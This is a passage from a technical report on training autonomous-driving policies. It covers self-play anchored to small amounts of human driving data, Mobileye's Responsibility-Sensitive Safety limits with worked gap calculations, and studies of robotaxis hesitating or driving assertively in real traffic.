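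The right of way that emerged also differed from the legal one. Pal and colleagues counted a car as respecting right of way if it let cars that had reached the intersection earlier leave first, and the trained cars did so about 85% of the time. That custom is sensible at a four-way stop, but at a roundabout it would require a circulating driver to stop for anyone who had reached the entry first.

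## Adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play

Self-play can produce conventions that human drivers don't share, as in Tartu, where the wrong car often yielded. Gigaflow's developers relied on a long list of hand-set rewards to get sensible driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) instead used a very simple reward and 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Among replayed human drivers, the resulting policy caused a collision in 0.7% of tests, compared with 2.1% for the same self-play without human data. The policy trained with human data also took longer to reach its goals, partly because it let other cars pass first.

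### A penalty for departing from human habits

Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small neural network to imitate human driving. They took 200 nine-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of traffic scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, and used only the motion of Waymo's own vehicle, which an expert was driving by hand. The network learned to predict the driver's next movement from what the vehicle could observe, a technique known as behavioural cloning.

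The resulting policy drives badly, reaching its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of tests where the other drivers were replayed from recordings. But it doesn't have to drive, because it is used only as an anchor, a fixed record of what people tend to do.

In the next step, a new policy learns from scratch by self-play, controlling every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. Each gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. Training minimises

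L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × average of D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o)).

L_PPO is the loss used by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and reducing it raises the expected return. The rest is the penalty for departing from human habits. Given an observation o, τ are the anchor's probabilities for the possible actions and π_θ are the new policy's, where θ are the weights of the new policy's network. The constant λ, here 0.075, sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers situations that arise in the new policy's self-play, including many that never occurred in the 30 minutes of recordings.

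D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = sum over actions a of τ(a) × ln(τ(a)/π(a)).

It is zero if the policy and the anchor agree exactly, and large if the policy almost never does something that people often do.

Suppose a car at a merge can only wait or go, and the anchor waits with probability 0.9. If the policy waits half the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. If the policy waits only 1% of the time, the divergence is 3.82. Multiplying these divergences by λ gives penalties of 0.03 and 0.29 points.

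These numbers are small, but so is the reward for hurrying. Suppose the gap is safe, and the car will reach its goal in four seconds if it goes now or in five if it waits. The study discounted rewards by 1% for every tenth of a second, so the goal is worth 0.67 points if the car goes and 0.61 if it waits. Plain self-play therefore learns to go every time. If we treat this as a single decision, the reward minus the penalty is highest when the car goes 27% of the time. If going were certain to cause a crash, the best share would be 0.4%, well below the anchor's 10%. Human habits therefore influence the policy most when the choice barely changes the reward, and the policy can still learn to avoid the anchor's worst mistakes.

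### Results among replayed drivers

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 scenarios not used in training. The policy drove Waymo's vehicle in log replay. They compared it with SMART, an imitation model trained on all 500,000 of the dataset's training scenarios and then fine-tuned in simulation. Route progress is the share of the recorded driver's route that the car covered. A clean run reaches the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

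| Policy | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Route progress | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
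| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 88.5% | 65.4% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of a model trained on 2,500 times as much human data. But the share of clean runs hardly changed, because the new policy left the road more often.

Total collisions also fell less than at-fault collisions did. Subtracting one from the other shows that not-at-fault collisions rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. The study counts a collision as at-fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it, so a car isn't at fault if it waits where the recorded driver didn't and a replayed car hits it from behind. A real driver would usually have braked, so log replay may explain most of the increase. The increase disappeared with 30 hours of human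 data.

The anchored policy's crashes were also less severe. In 23.3% of plain self-play's at-fault collisions, the car's velocity changed by more than 15 miles per hour (24 km/h), the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With the anchor, the share was 2.0%.

The 30 minutes cover only the driving that the anchor imitated. Self-play also used maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenarios, and the number of scenarios mattered a great deal. With the same 30-minute anchor but only ten scenarios, the at-fault collision rate was 14%. A developer starting in a new city would need more than half an hour of recordings, although maps and starting positions are easier to collect than good examples of human driving.

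### Waiting as a human habit

In the example Cornelisse and colleagues illustrate, the plain self-play policy drove through narrow gaps in traffic, while the anchored policy waited for the other vehicles to pass. In their videos, the anchored policy also kept more distance from the car ahead, cut in less and yielded more at intersections.

Episodes lasted 6.4 seconds on average with the anchored policy and 3.8 seconds with plain self-play. Route progress doesn't show this difference because it measures how far a car gets, not how long it takes. The averages also don't separate waiting for a gap from driving more slowly on an open road. The researchers say the plain self-play policy drove very fast, so much of the 2.6-second difference probably had nothing to do with yielding.

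Compared with the recorded drivers, the anchored policy seems to have spent little of the extra time waiting unnecessarily. Each goal was the recorded driver's position at the end of the nine-second recording, so even the anchored policy usually got there early. Measured along the route, it was on average 5.6 metres from where the human driver had been at the same moment, compared with 13.3 metres for plain self-play.

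Other drivers therefore expect some waiting. The recorded drivers had planned their movements around a person who let certain cars go first, so a policy that took those gaps was more likely to hit someone. An autonomous car that never waited would be as hard to predict as one that waited too long. But a car following a fixed ten-second gap rule still waits far longer than people do.

Cornelisse and colleagues argue that cars trained by plain self-play rush because their reward is discounted, so arriving even a tenth of a second sooner earns more. People want to arrive on time but don't usually try to arrive as early as possible. A developer could also reduce the discount or penalise speeding, but would then have to decide how much patience is right in each situation. The anchor provides an estimate of this from human driving.

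### Traffic that reacts

The main limit of these results is that replayed drivers can't negotiate. Waiting for everyone to pass is often the safest choice in such traffic, which suits the anchored policy's behavior well. The test therefore measures how well a policy fits in with human habits, but not whether it can negotiate with another driver over who goes first.

A policy can do very well in log replay without learning to deal with drivers who respond. The researchers trained some policies directly among replayed drivers, where a car can learn that nobody will react to it. These policies had at-fault collision rates of only 0.2% to 0.3% in log replay, lower than any anchored self-play policy in the table. When copies of them drove with each other, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

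Cornelisse and colleagues also picked the 200 held-out scenarios in which the Waymo vehicle's path crossed the most other paths, and ran each one ten times. They tested the policies against both replayed drivers and cars following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). All the policies below trained on 50,000 scenarios.

| Human driving | At-fault collisions, replay | At-fault collisions, IDM | Clean runs, replay | Clean runs, IDM |
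|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.9% | 90.8% |

With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell by nearly half among replayed drivers but by only about a quarter among IDM cars, where the share of clean runs didn't improve. For policies trained on 10,000 scenarios, the same anchor slightly raised at-fault collisions among IDM cars, from 3.2% to 3.5%. Most of these differences in IDM traffic are small enough to be due to chance. Still, part of the anchor's advantage in log replay seems to arise because replayed drivers, unlike IDM cars, never brake for a car that cuts in.

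IDM cars can't settle the question either, because they don't respond to creeping. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) introduces a broader benchmark, BehaviorBench, with eight kinds of traffic. These include IDM cars, replayed drivers, an imitation model, and self-play policies that drive cautiously, normally or aggressively. A plain self-play policy almost never caused a collision among copies of itself. Its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars, and highest among replayed drivers. The rate among IDM cars did not fall steadily over 100 billion training steps, so more self-play alone is unlikely to replace the human data.

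In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of the anchoring method on this benchmark. They took a policy already trained for 100 billion steps of self-play and trained it for another billion, with or without a penalty for departing from an imitation policy. The table gives scores out of 100 that combine clean completion, comfort and lane keeping.

| Scenarios | Traffic | Further self-play | Further self-play with anchor |
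|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 interactive | Average of all eight | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| 1,000 interactive | IDM | 50.9 | 44.9 |
| 1,000 interactive | Log replay | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| 1,000 random | Average of all eight | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| 1,000 random | IDM | 65.3 | 69.3 |
| 1,000 random | Log replay | 66.1 | 62.7 |

The anchor brought no average gain in the interactive scenarios and a small one in the random scenarios. Among IDM cars, the anchored policy did worse in one set and better in the other, so the results don't show whether anchoring generally helps or harms in reactive traffic. This was also a harder test of anchoring than the original, because the anchor was present for only the last 1% of training, when the policy's driving behavior was already established.

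The starting policy was too hesitant, unlike the hasty one in the anchoring study. In the interactive scenarios, it ran out of time in 23.1% of tests, often because it kept yielding, and caused a collision in only 3.8%. It had learned from a more detailed reward and was driving in its "normal" style. Whether self-play produces a car that waits too little or too long therefore depends heavily on the reward, and training a car to be as patient as human drivers may not help if it already hesitates.

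Wei and colleagues reduced these time-outs without human data. Their method returns to a moment before the failure and lets the same policy try again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. If a retry reaches the goal without causing new problems for other vehicles or making existing ones happen sooner, and succeeds again in a second run, the policy learns to drive that way in its normal style. In the interactive scenarios, the new policy completed 46% of the tests in which the old one had timed out, compared with 5% after ordinary further self-play. Its at-fault collision rate was 2.6%, compared with 3.8% for the old policy and 2.2% after ordinary further self-play. Much of the old policy's waiting was therefore avoidable, at least in simulation.

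### An earlier version and a larger anchor

Two of the researchers, Cornelisse and Vinitsky, had tried the same idea two years earlier in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024). Their method, human-regularised PPO, also used 30 minutes of human driving and the same kind of KL penalty. But their simulator was much slower, so self-play covered only 200 scenarios and 140 million steps, less than a hundredth of the later study's total.

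The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 unfamiliar scenarios, where they controlled a randomly chosen vehicle among replayed drivers. Plain self-play collided in 27.3% of tests and reached its goal in 67.4%. With the penalty, it collided in 14.7% and reached its goal in 76.3%. The imitation policy alone collided about as often, in 14.4% of tests, but reached its goal in only 44.0%, so adding self-play made the car much better at reaching its goal with almost no increase in collisions.

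The benefit was largest where vehicles had to coordinate. In the training scenarios, vehicles using plain self-play collided in 40% to 65% of cases where their path crossed at least one other. The anchored policy's collision rate stayed fairly steady as the number of crossings grew. Cornelisse and Vinitsky noticed that a stronger penalty made cars leave the road more often, because the cars copied some of the anchor's mistakes. This may explain the similar increase in the 2026 study. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledged that replayed drivers don't react, and suggested tests with IDM cars or with people driving in virtual reality. The 2026 study included IDM cars, but not people.

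*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, an imitation model with about 3.2 million parameters trained on the full Waymo dataset. The anchor's input covers the whole scene, while the input to the self-play policy, which has about 65,000 parameters, covers only what is near its own vehicle. The anchor can therefore account for a car that is missing from the policy's input. The anchor is needed only during training, and the finished policy runs about ten times as fast as the large model.

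SPACeR also measures the divergence in the opposite direction, as D_KL(π ‖ τ). Suppose that half of human drivers would go at a certain gap and half would wait, and that the policy goes 99% of the time. The 2026 penalty, before multiplying by λ, is then 1.61, and it grows without limit as the policy's chance of waiting approaches zero. SPACeR's penalty is 0.64 and can't exceed 0.69 here. It mainly discourages actions that people rarely take, so a car can commit to one of several human habits without a large penalty, while the 2026 version pushes the car to keep using all of them some of the time. A car that commits might be easier for others to predict, but neither study tested this.

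SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for human-regularised PPO. The large imitation model was the most realistic, at 0.766, but it collided more often. SPACeR collided in 3.6% of cases and plain self-play in 3.8%, a difference too small to show an improvement in safety.

The quality of the anchor mattered surprisingly little. Chang and colleagues replaced the large model with one a tenth of its size that scored only 0.636 on its own, and the resulting policy still scored 0.732. This fits the 2026 finding that an anchor trained on 30 minutes of data can still be useful even though it drives poorly. They could also remove the reward for reaching a goal once the anchor was in place, which made the driving slightly more realistic. That reward encourages cars to accelerate unnaturally, much as it did in the 2026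 study's plain self-play.

In SPACeR's main experiment, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that the policy could therefore have learned some human habits from them instead of from the anchor. In the 2026 study, the policy controlled every road user during self-play, which makes the effect of the 30 minutes of human driving easier to isolate.

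SPACeR's trained cars could also provide better test traffic than replayed drivers, because they can react to the car being tested. Chang and colleagues used them as the surrounding traffic in tests of 38 other driving policies. The policies' scores matched their log-replay scores less closely than when the large imitation model drove the traffic. The researchers interpret this as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more, but it could equally mean that they react in ways people wouldn't. Only tests with human drivers could distinguish these explanations, and none of the anchoring studies included such tests.

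## Mobileye's proposal: learned negotiation inside fixed safety limits

Training with human data lowered the rate of at-fault collisions, but none of the training methods described so far brought it to zero. Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argued in 2016 that rewards alone can't guarantee safety. They proposed that a learned policy should negotiate with other drivers, while hand-written limits block any movement that could make the car responsible for a crash. Because these limits require the car to keep a provably safe distance, it has to pass up some gaps that people take.

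### Why a penalty for crashing isn't enough

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) used the double merge as their example in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. In a double merge, cars arrive from two sides and some on each side have to cross to the other (Tang later simulated a similar layout). They considered this merge notoriously hard to handle with hand-written rules, or by listing every path that every car might take, so they wanted a policy that learns. But reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and a very rare crash hardly changes that average.

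Suppose a completed merge earns 1 point and a missed one earns nothing. A careful policy completes 90% of its merges and never crashes. A reckless policy crashes once in a million merges and completes the rest. With a crash penalty of 10,000 points, the reckless policy averages 0.99 points and the careful one 0.9, so training favours the reckless one. The penalty has to exceed 100,000 points before the careful policy scores higher. In general, a crash with probability p and penalty r lowers the average by pr. The other rewards lie between −1 and 1, so r has to be much larger than 1/p.

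A penalty of a million points would be enough in this example, since the reckless policy's true average is then about zero. But the algorithm has to estimate that average from samples. In a batch of 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that the reckless policy doesn't crash and looks better. If it crashes once, the batch average drops to about −99. Most corrections therefore move the policy slightly in the wrong direction, and a few change it drastically. After a crash, the algorithm also makes everything the car did in that attempt less likely, including the parts it did well.

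Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the variance of the return is about pr². In the example, the variance is a million, so the standard deviation is 1,000 points, while the two policies differ by 0.9. They wanted p to be around one in a billion, which requires a penalty far above a billion. With a penalty of ten billion, measuring a policy's average return to within 0.1 points would take about 10 trillion attempts. At 25 seconds each, the length of a double merge in their simulation, that is roughly 8 million years of driving, more than 800 times the amount in Gigaflow's whole training run. They think subtracting a baseline, as the critic does in the Parma experiments, doesn't help enough, because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate.

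Gigaflow's results suggest that the argument is weaker in practice than in theory. Its crash penalty was only a few points, yet its cars drove 3 million kilometres between incidents. A small penalty can be enough when avoiding a crash takes little time, because driving recklessly then earns no extra reward. The problem is worst at a tight merge, where safety and progress conflict. Even Gigaflow's figure falls far short of a guarantee, and it was measured among copies of one policy.

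### Learned desires and a planner that doesn't learn

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the policy in two. A learned part outputs what they call Desires, and a planner that involves no learning turns these into a path. The Desires are a target speed, a position across the lanes in half-lane steps, and a label for each nearby vehicle. Each label specifies whether to give way to that vehicle, go ahead of it, or keep clear of its path.

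The planner looks one second ahead and gives each possible path a penalty for departing from the Desires. The car should reach the point where the paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle to give way, or at least half a second before it to go ahead. Suppose the other vehicle will arrive in 0.8 seconds and a possible path gets the car there in 0.5. If the label is "go ahead", the path misses the required margin by 0.2 seconds and gets a small penalty. If the label is "give way", it misses by 0.8 seconds and gets a larger penalty, so the planner will favor a slower path.

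The planner also has hard constraints that reject any path that leaves the roadway or comes close to where another vehicle is likely to be at about the same time, however well it fits the Desires. A badly trained network might yield to the wrong car or miss its merge, but the constraints should stop it from causing a crash. The network therefore doesn't have to be trained with an enormous penalty for crashes.

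It reaches its Desires through a series of small choices. It first decides whether to change lanes, and if so whether to go, stay or "push", which means aiming for the line between the two lanes. The designers supplied this manoeuvre, whereas Saxena and colleagues' policy learned to edge over by itself. It then chooses the speed and the labels. Small choices make learning less noisy, because the algorithm can evaluate a label over the next two or three seconds instead of all 25.

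In their experiment, the researchers first trained the networks to imitate human drivers, then divided the simulated cars into two groups. One group learned while the other drove with a fixed policy. When learning leveled off, the groups swapped roles, for ten rounds in all. The reward covered the merge, the smoothness of the drive and the comfort of other drivers.

The researchers published videos of the trained cars but no success rates, crash rates or waiting times. They called the experiment a demonstration because nobody else could reproduce it without their proprietary software and data. The experiment shows that the two parts can work together in a negotiation, but not that the car waits less than one that follows a fixed yielding rule.

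The hard constraints could also allow a path that left the car unable to stop in time. A car at 16 metres per second, the speed in the paper's example, needs 16 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If a stationary vehicle is 25 metres ahead, a path at constant speed is clear for the next second but ends 9 metres from the vehicle, too close for the car to stop.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

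A year later, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a fuller set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It turns this duty into five rules. A driver must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right of way as given and not taken, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

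They also wanted to avoid overcautious driving. They give the example of a valid but useless rule that lets a car change lanes only if it would fit without any other driver adjusting. A fixed gap rule follows the same reasoning. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) treats this point as a sixth rule, against waiting forever for a perfect gap.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

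v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if that is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The formula covers a worst case in which the front car brakes at b_max until it stops. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 5.25 metres before it responds and 15.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 6.25 metres while braking, so the safe distance is about 14 metres. If the rear car takes 1 second to respond and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 29 metres.

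When the distance stops being safe, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. If it does, it will stop in time in any case the parameters allow. Once the distance is safe, the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment, so the car doesn't have to predict the rest of the drive, which solves the problem with the one-second plan. The car checks each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest result.

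RSS is meant to guarantee that the car won't be to blame for a crash, not that it will never be in one. On a busy highway, other vehicles can surround a car and hit it whatever it does. Hasuo's introduction to the theory, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), explains that the proof assumes the other vehicles act responsibly too.

### Priority at a roundabout

Two vehicles on different routes, such as a roundabout and its entry road, are at a safe distance under RSS in any of three cases:

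- The car without priority can still stop before it reaches the other route.
- One car is ahead, and the other can stop behind it even if the first brakes hard.
- The two cars can't be at the shared point at the same time, whatever they do within the limits.

The first case allows the waiting car to creep forward as long as it can still stop outside the circle. The second allows it to enter in front of a driver who has priority if that driver can stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this crucial in dense traffic.

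In the opening example, the circulating car was 24 metres away and moving at 8 metres per second. Suppose its driver is a person, so the slower values apply, with ρ at 1 second and b_min at 3 metres per second squared. If the entering car might stop dead in the lane, the safe distance is 25.7 metres, so the entering car has to wait. It creeps forward, and the circulating driver brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared. Two seconds later, the circulating car is 12 metres away and moving at 4 metres per second. The safe distance has fallen to 11 metres, so the entering car may go.

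A car following a 4.5-second gap rule would still wait, so RSS leaves room for negotiation that a fixed rule doesn't. RSS also allows for some slow reactions. The 25.7 metres is calculated for a driver who speeds up for a second before braking, so a driver who holds their speed could take nearly 1.9 seconds to react and still stop in time.

But RSS covers only whether the other driver can stop, not whether the car may legally make them do so, so the car also needs to follow the traffic rules. An entry close to the RSS limit could force a driver with priority to brake at 3 metres per second squared, which a German court might well call a substantial impediment.

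The principle that right of way is given, not taken, applies to the driver who has priority. If a car is stuck in a junction when the lights change, a driver with a green light must brake for it, provided they are far enough away to stop. At a roundabout, a circulating car must brake for one that entered at a safe distance. If the other car entered too late, it is to blame for any crash, but the circulating car must still avoid the crash if it can without causing another.

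*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) objects that RSS doesn't explain what right of way is or when it passes from one car to another. It argues that without a more specific rule, most people give right of way to whoever can occupy the space faster and more easily, which is close to what the Delft drivers did. RSS takes the priority of each route as given, which works at a signed roundabout but doesn't settle who goes first in a zipper merge.

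RSS would address part of the problem in Tartu, where the wrong car often yielded. It would keep a car on the side road from pulling out too close to one on the main road. It would not keep a main-road car from stopping for no reason, because the limits can only forbid a movement. The learned policy determines whether the car goes when the limits allow it.

### How the limits bring back waiting

The limits are much stricter when both cars are moving. Suppose an autonomous car is merging from a ramp between two cars on the highway, and all three are travelling at 10 metres per second. The autonomous car reacts quickly, so it needs 14 metres to the car in front. The human driver behind needs 29 metres. Including 4.5 metres for the autonomous car itself, the gap must be about 47 metres long.

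Drivers who follow two seconds apart leave a gap of 20 metres, so in steady traffic every gap is too short. If the driver behind slows by 2 metres per second, opening the other 27 metres needed takes about 14 seconds, during which the merging car travels nearly 140 metres along the ramp. A human driver would probably move over much sooner and let the distance grow afterwards, which RSS counts as cutting in.

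Using the quicker values for the driver behind would shorten the space to about 33 metres but undermine the guarantee, because a person who takes one second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared can't be relied on to stop within a distance calculated for a machine. The autonomous car's fast reactions help it follow others closely but not merge in front of a person.

In a traffic jam moving at 5 metres per second, the same calculation gives a gap of about 22 metres, including 4 metres for the car itself. The cars in the jam described earlier were 2 metres apart. Even a driver who wants to help is unlikely to leave a 22-metre gap, and another car would probably take it first.

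Recorded merges support this. The human drivers in Yan and Liu's I-80 recordings came within 9.5 metres of another vehicle on average. At their average speed, the formula requires 10.2 metres with the quicker values and 21.3 with the slower ones. Some drivers may have been going more slowly when they were closest, but many of the merges would probably still have broken the limits.

The learned policy can't remove this wait by negotiating better, because the safety limits override it. The limits may also make its negotiation less effective. If the policy edges the car over and the limits force it back, the other driver sees the car start and stop, which in the Delft model makes the car's next move harder to predict. A policy trained with the limits in place could learn to signal earlier, from positions where the limits won't interfere.

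### Measuring the cost and tuning the limits

*Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* acknowledges that proving a car safe may require conservative or highly restrictive driving. To reduce this problem for RSS, the paper allows for swerving. Swerving could shorten the distance a car needs on an open road, but it will help less at a merge, where cars are often competing for the space to the side.

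A better planner can also recover some of the time. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) extends RSS and combines it with a new motion planner. In simulated lane merges, it reduced merging time by 73.5% and the length of road used by 53.0%. Formal limits therefore don't have to make a merge slow. But these reductions come from the whole system, so they don't show how much time the limits themselves add. Measuring that would require comparing the same learned policy with and without the limits, in traffic that reacts to the vehicle.

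The usual reply to complaints about delay is that the parameters can be adjusted. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the values trade safety against usefulness. If a car had to allow for the car in front stopping instantly, the distances of 14 and 29 metres in the example would increase to 20 and 35 metres. The researchers want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ between human drivers and machines and between dry and icy roads.

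Researchers have also looked to human driving for parameter values. *eRSS-RAMP* cites a parameter analysis on German highways and a calibration against recorded everyday driving. Both concern one car following another, so their values may not suit a merge, where the driver behind has to react to a car that has just moved in ahead.

Tuning RSS to human driving also weakens its safety guarantee. Suppose recordings show that drivers rarely brake harder than 5 metres per second squared, and an engineer lowers b_max from 8 to 5. The safe distance at 10 metres per second falls from 14.1 to 10.4 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8, the rear car will hit it unless the rear car brakes harder than the 4 metres per second squared the formula assumes. People accept this risk every day, mostly without harm, because hard braking is rare and they can often see it coming. But Mobileye's researchers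 designed RSS for events too rare to learn from, and typical driving contains little information about them.

### Self-play and fixed limits in 2026

Mobileye has kept the two-part design. Mobileye (2018) described a test fleet whose driving policy it had trained by reinforcement learning to be assertive, within limits set by RSS. Amnon Shashua, its chief executive, explained the assertiveness in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), saying that merging into dense traffic takes negotiation and that a car that waits for an opening can block others trying to merge.

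Mobileye also wanted others to adopt the limits. Its *RSS Explained* presents them as a separate layer that works with any automated driving system, and says that Intel, which had bought Mobileye, would work with industry, governments and standards bodies towards a worldwide safety standard. An agreed standard would affect how long cars wait as well as how safe they are. A manufacturer that chooses its own values has a reason to choose long distances, since it is more likely to be taken to court over a crash than over a delay.

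Mobileye has since come to rely much more on self-play to train its learned driving policy. *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes Artificial Community Intelligence (ACI), which trains the policy among simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on maps of real roads. Like Gigaflow, ACI simulates what the sensors would report about other road users instead of producing camera images. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that Shashua told investors ACI can reach a billion training hours overnight. That is about 12 times the driving time in Gigaflow's whole training run.

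Safety-critical control stays with the formal safety layers, however much the policy trains. The 2017 paper's reason for this still applies. A simulator that perfectly predicts one policy's crash rate may mispredict another's. For example, a new policy might make an odd movement once in 100 million hours that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include that confusion. Self-play produces new policies all the time, and in Tartu it produced habits that would confuse people far more often than that.

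*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) extends Mobileye's argument about rare events to imitation learning. A driver often has several correct choices, such as going or waiting, but a recording shows only one. Ordinary examples therefore push the network in random directions, and this noise can drown out the few examples of a rare case. In the paper's model, the number of training steps needed grows with 1/p², where p is the frequency of the rare case, so a case that is ten times as rare needs a hundred times as many steps.

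They prove this for a small artificial network, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in showing that its rivals' methods will struggle. Still, the result suggests that simulation helps because developers can make rare cases common. If the same formula held for self-play, making a dangerous merge 1,000 times as frequent would cut the training needed to learn it by a factor of a million.

Mobileye's account of ACI omits merging times, crash rates and how often the safety layer overrides the learned policy. The override rate would show most directly how much negotiation the limits prevent. Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the company plans to launch the service in an American city that year. The service would test the learned policy and safety layer together among human drivers.

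## Robotaxis in real traffic: hesitation, assertiveness and crash records

Robotaxis already negotiate with human drivers every day. Waymo had driverless taxis in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Its cars were known for years for hesitating, and since 2025 the company has made them drive more assertively. They have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but crash figures don't measure how long the cars wait at merges and roundabouts or how they enter.

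### Stopping where people expect a car to go

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos for *The Halting Problem*, most of it filmed by enthusiasts in the back seat. University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of their examples. A family of four is waiting at the kerb to cross a residential street where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and apologises, explaining that it is a self-driving car.

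The car's slowing down suggested that it was giving way, and after it had stood still for 11 seconds, almost anyone would have concluded that it was. The Austrian supreme court's rule that a driver who visibly stops gives up priority is based on the same expectation. But the car had probably stopped only because people were close to its path, and its movement didn't show whether it was waiting for them or about to go.

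The same thing happens between cars. *Walking with Robots* (2026) summarises cases from the study in which self-driving cars appeared to wait for another car, then started moving just as that car did.

In an earlier collection of 93 videos, Brown found one in which, according to Vice, a Google car crept forward at a four-way stop to show that it was going, but moved so little that the other driver didn't notice. In another video, two self-driving cars kept a safe distance from each other at a red light. A driver took the space between them as an invitation to merge, because people rarely leave that much room at a red light.

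Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States himself. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says they take a very long time to decide whether to go at four-way stops, and sometimes start at the same moment as another car, then stop again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who films self-driving shuttle buses, argues that stopping is not always the safe option. She says the vehicle should accelerate quickly if people are making room. The university doesn't name the companies or date the footage, so some of it may be older than Waymo's changes.

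Videos like these can show how a misunderstanding develops, but not how often it happens, because people are more likely to upload a drive in which something went wrong. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* avoided this problem by searching recorded Waymo and Lyft data for every conflict at intersections with stop signs on all sides. It found 524 merging conflicts between an automated vehicle and a human driver, and the automated vehicle went first in 286 of them, or 55%. When the two paths crossed instead of merging, it went first in 211 of 446 conflicts, or 47%.

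These cars therefore did not always yield. But the study's ten-second cut-off excluded any car that waited at the line for longer than that after the other vehicle had passed, so the figures leave out the worst hesitation.

### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

People have complained about hesitant robotaxis since soon after the service began. Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018) reported that several of Waymo's neighbours in Chandler, Arizona, said they hated its vans, largely because they hesitated so long over one left turn across oncoming traffic. San Francisco officials later wrote that driverless cars had interfered with traffic and public transport, and asked regulators for restraint before any expansion, according to Fortune (2023).

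Waymo confirmed in mid-2025 that it was changing how its cars drive. SFist (2025) reported that one new behaviour was to start rolling at a crosswalk once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, explained the change by saying, "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable." He also said the company's data showed the cars had become safer, though SFist had not seen the data.

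In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), another Waymo product manager, Chris Ludwick, said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He said making them "confidently assertive" was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

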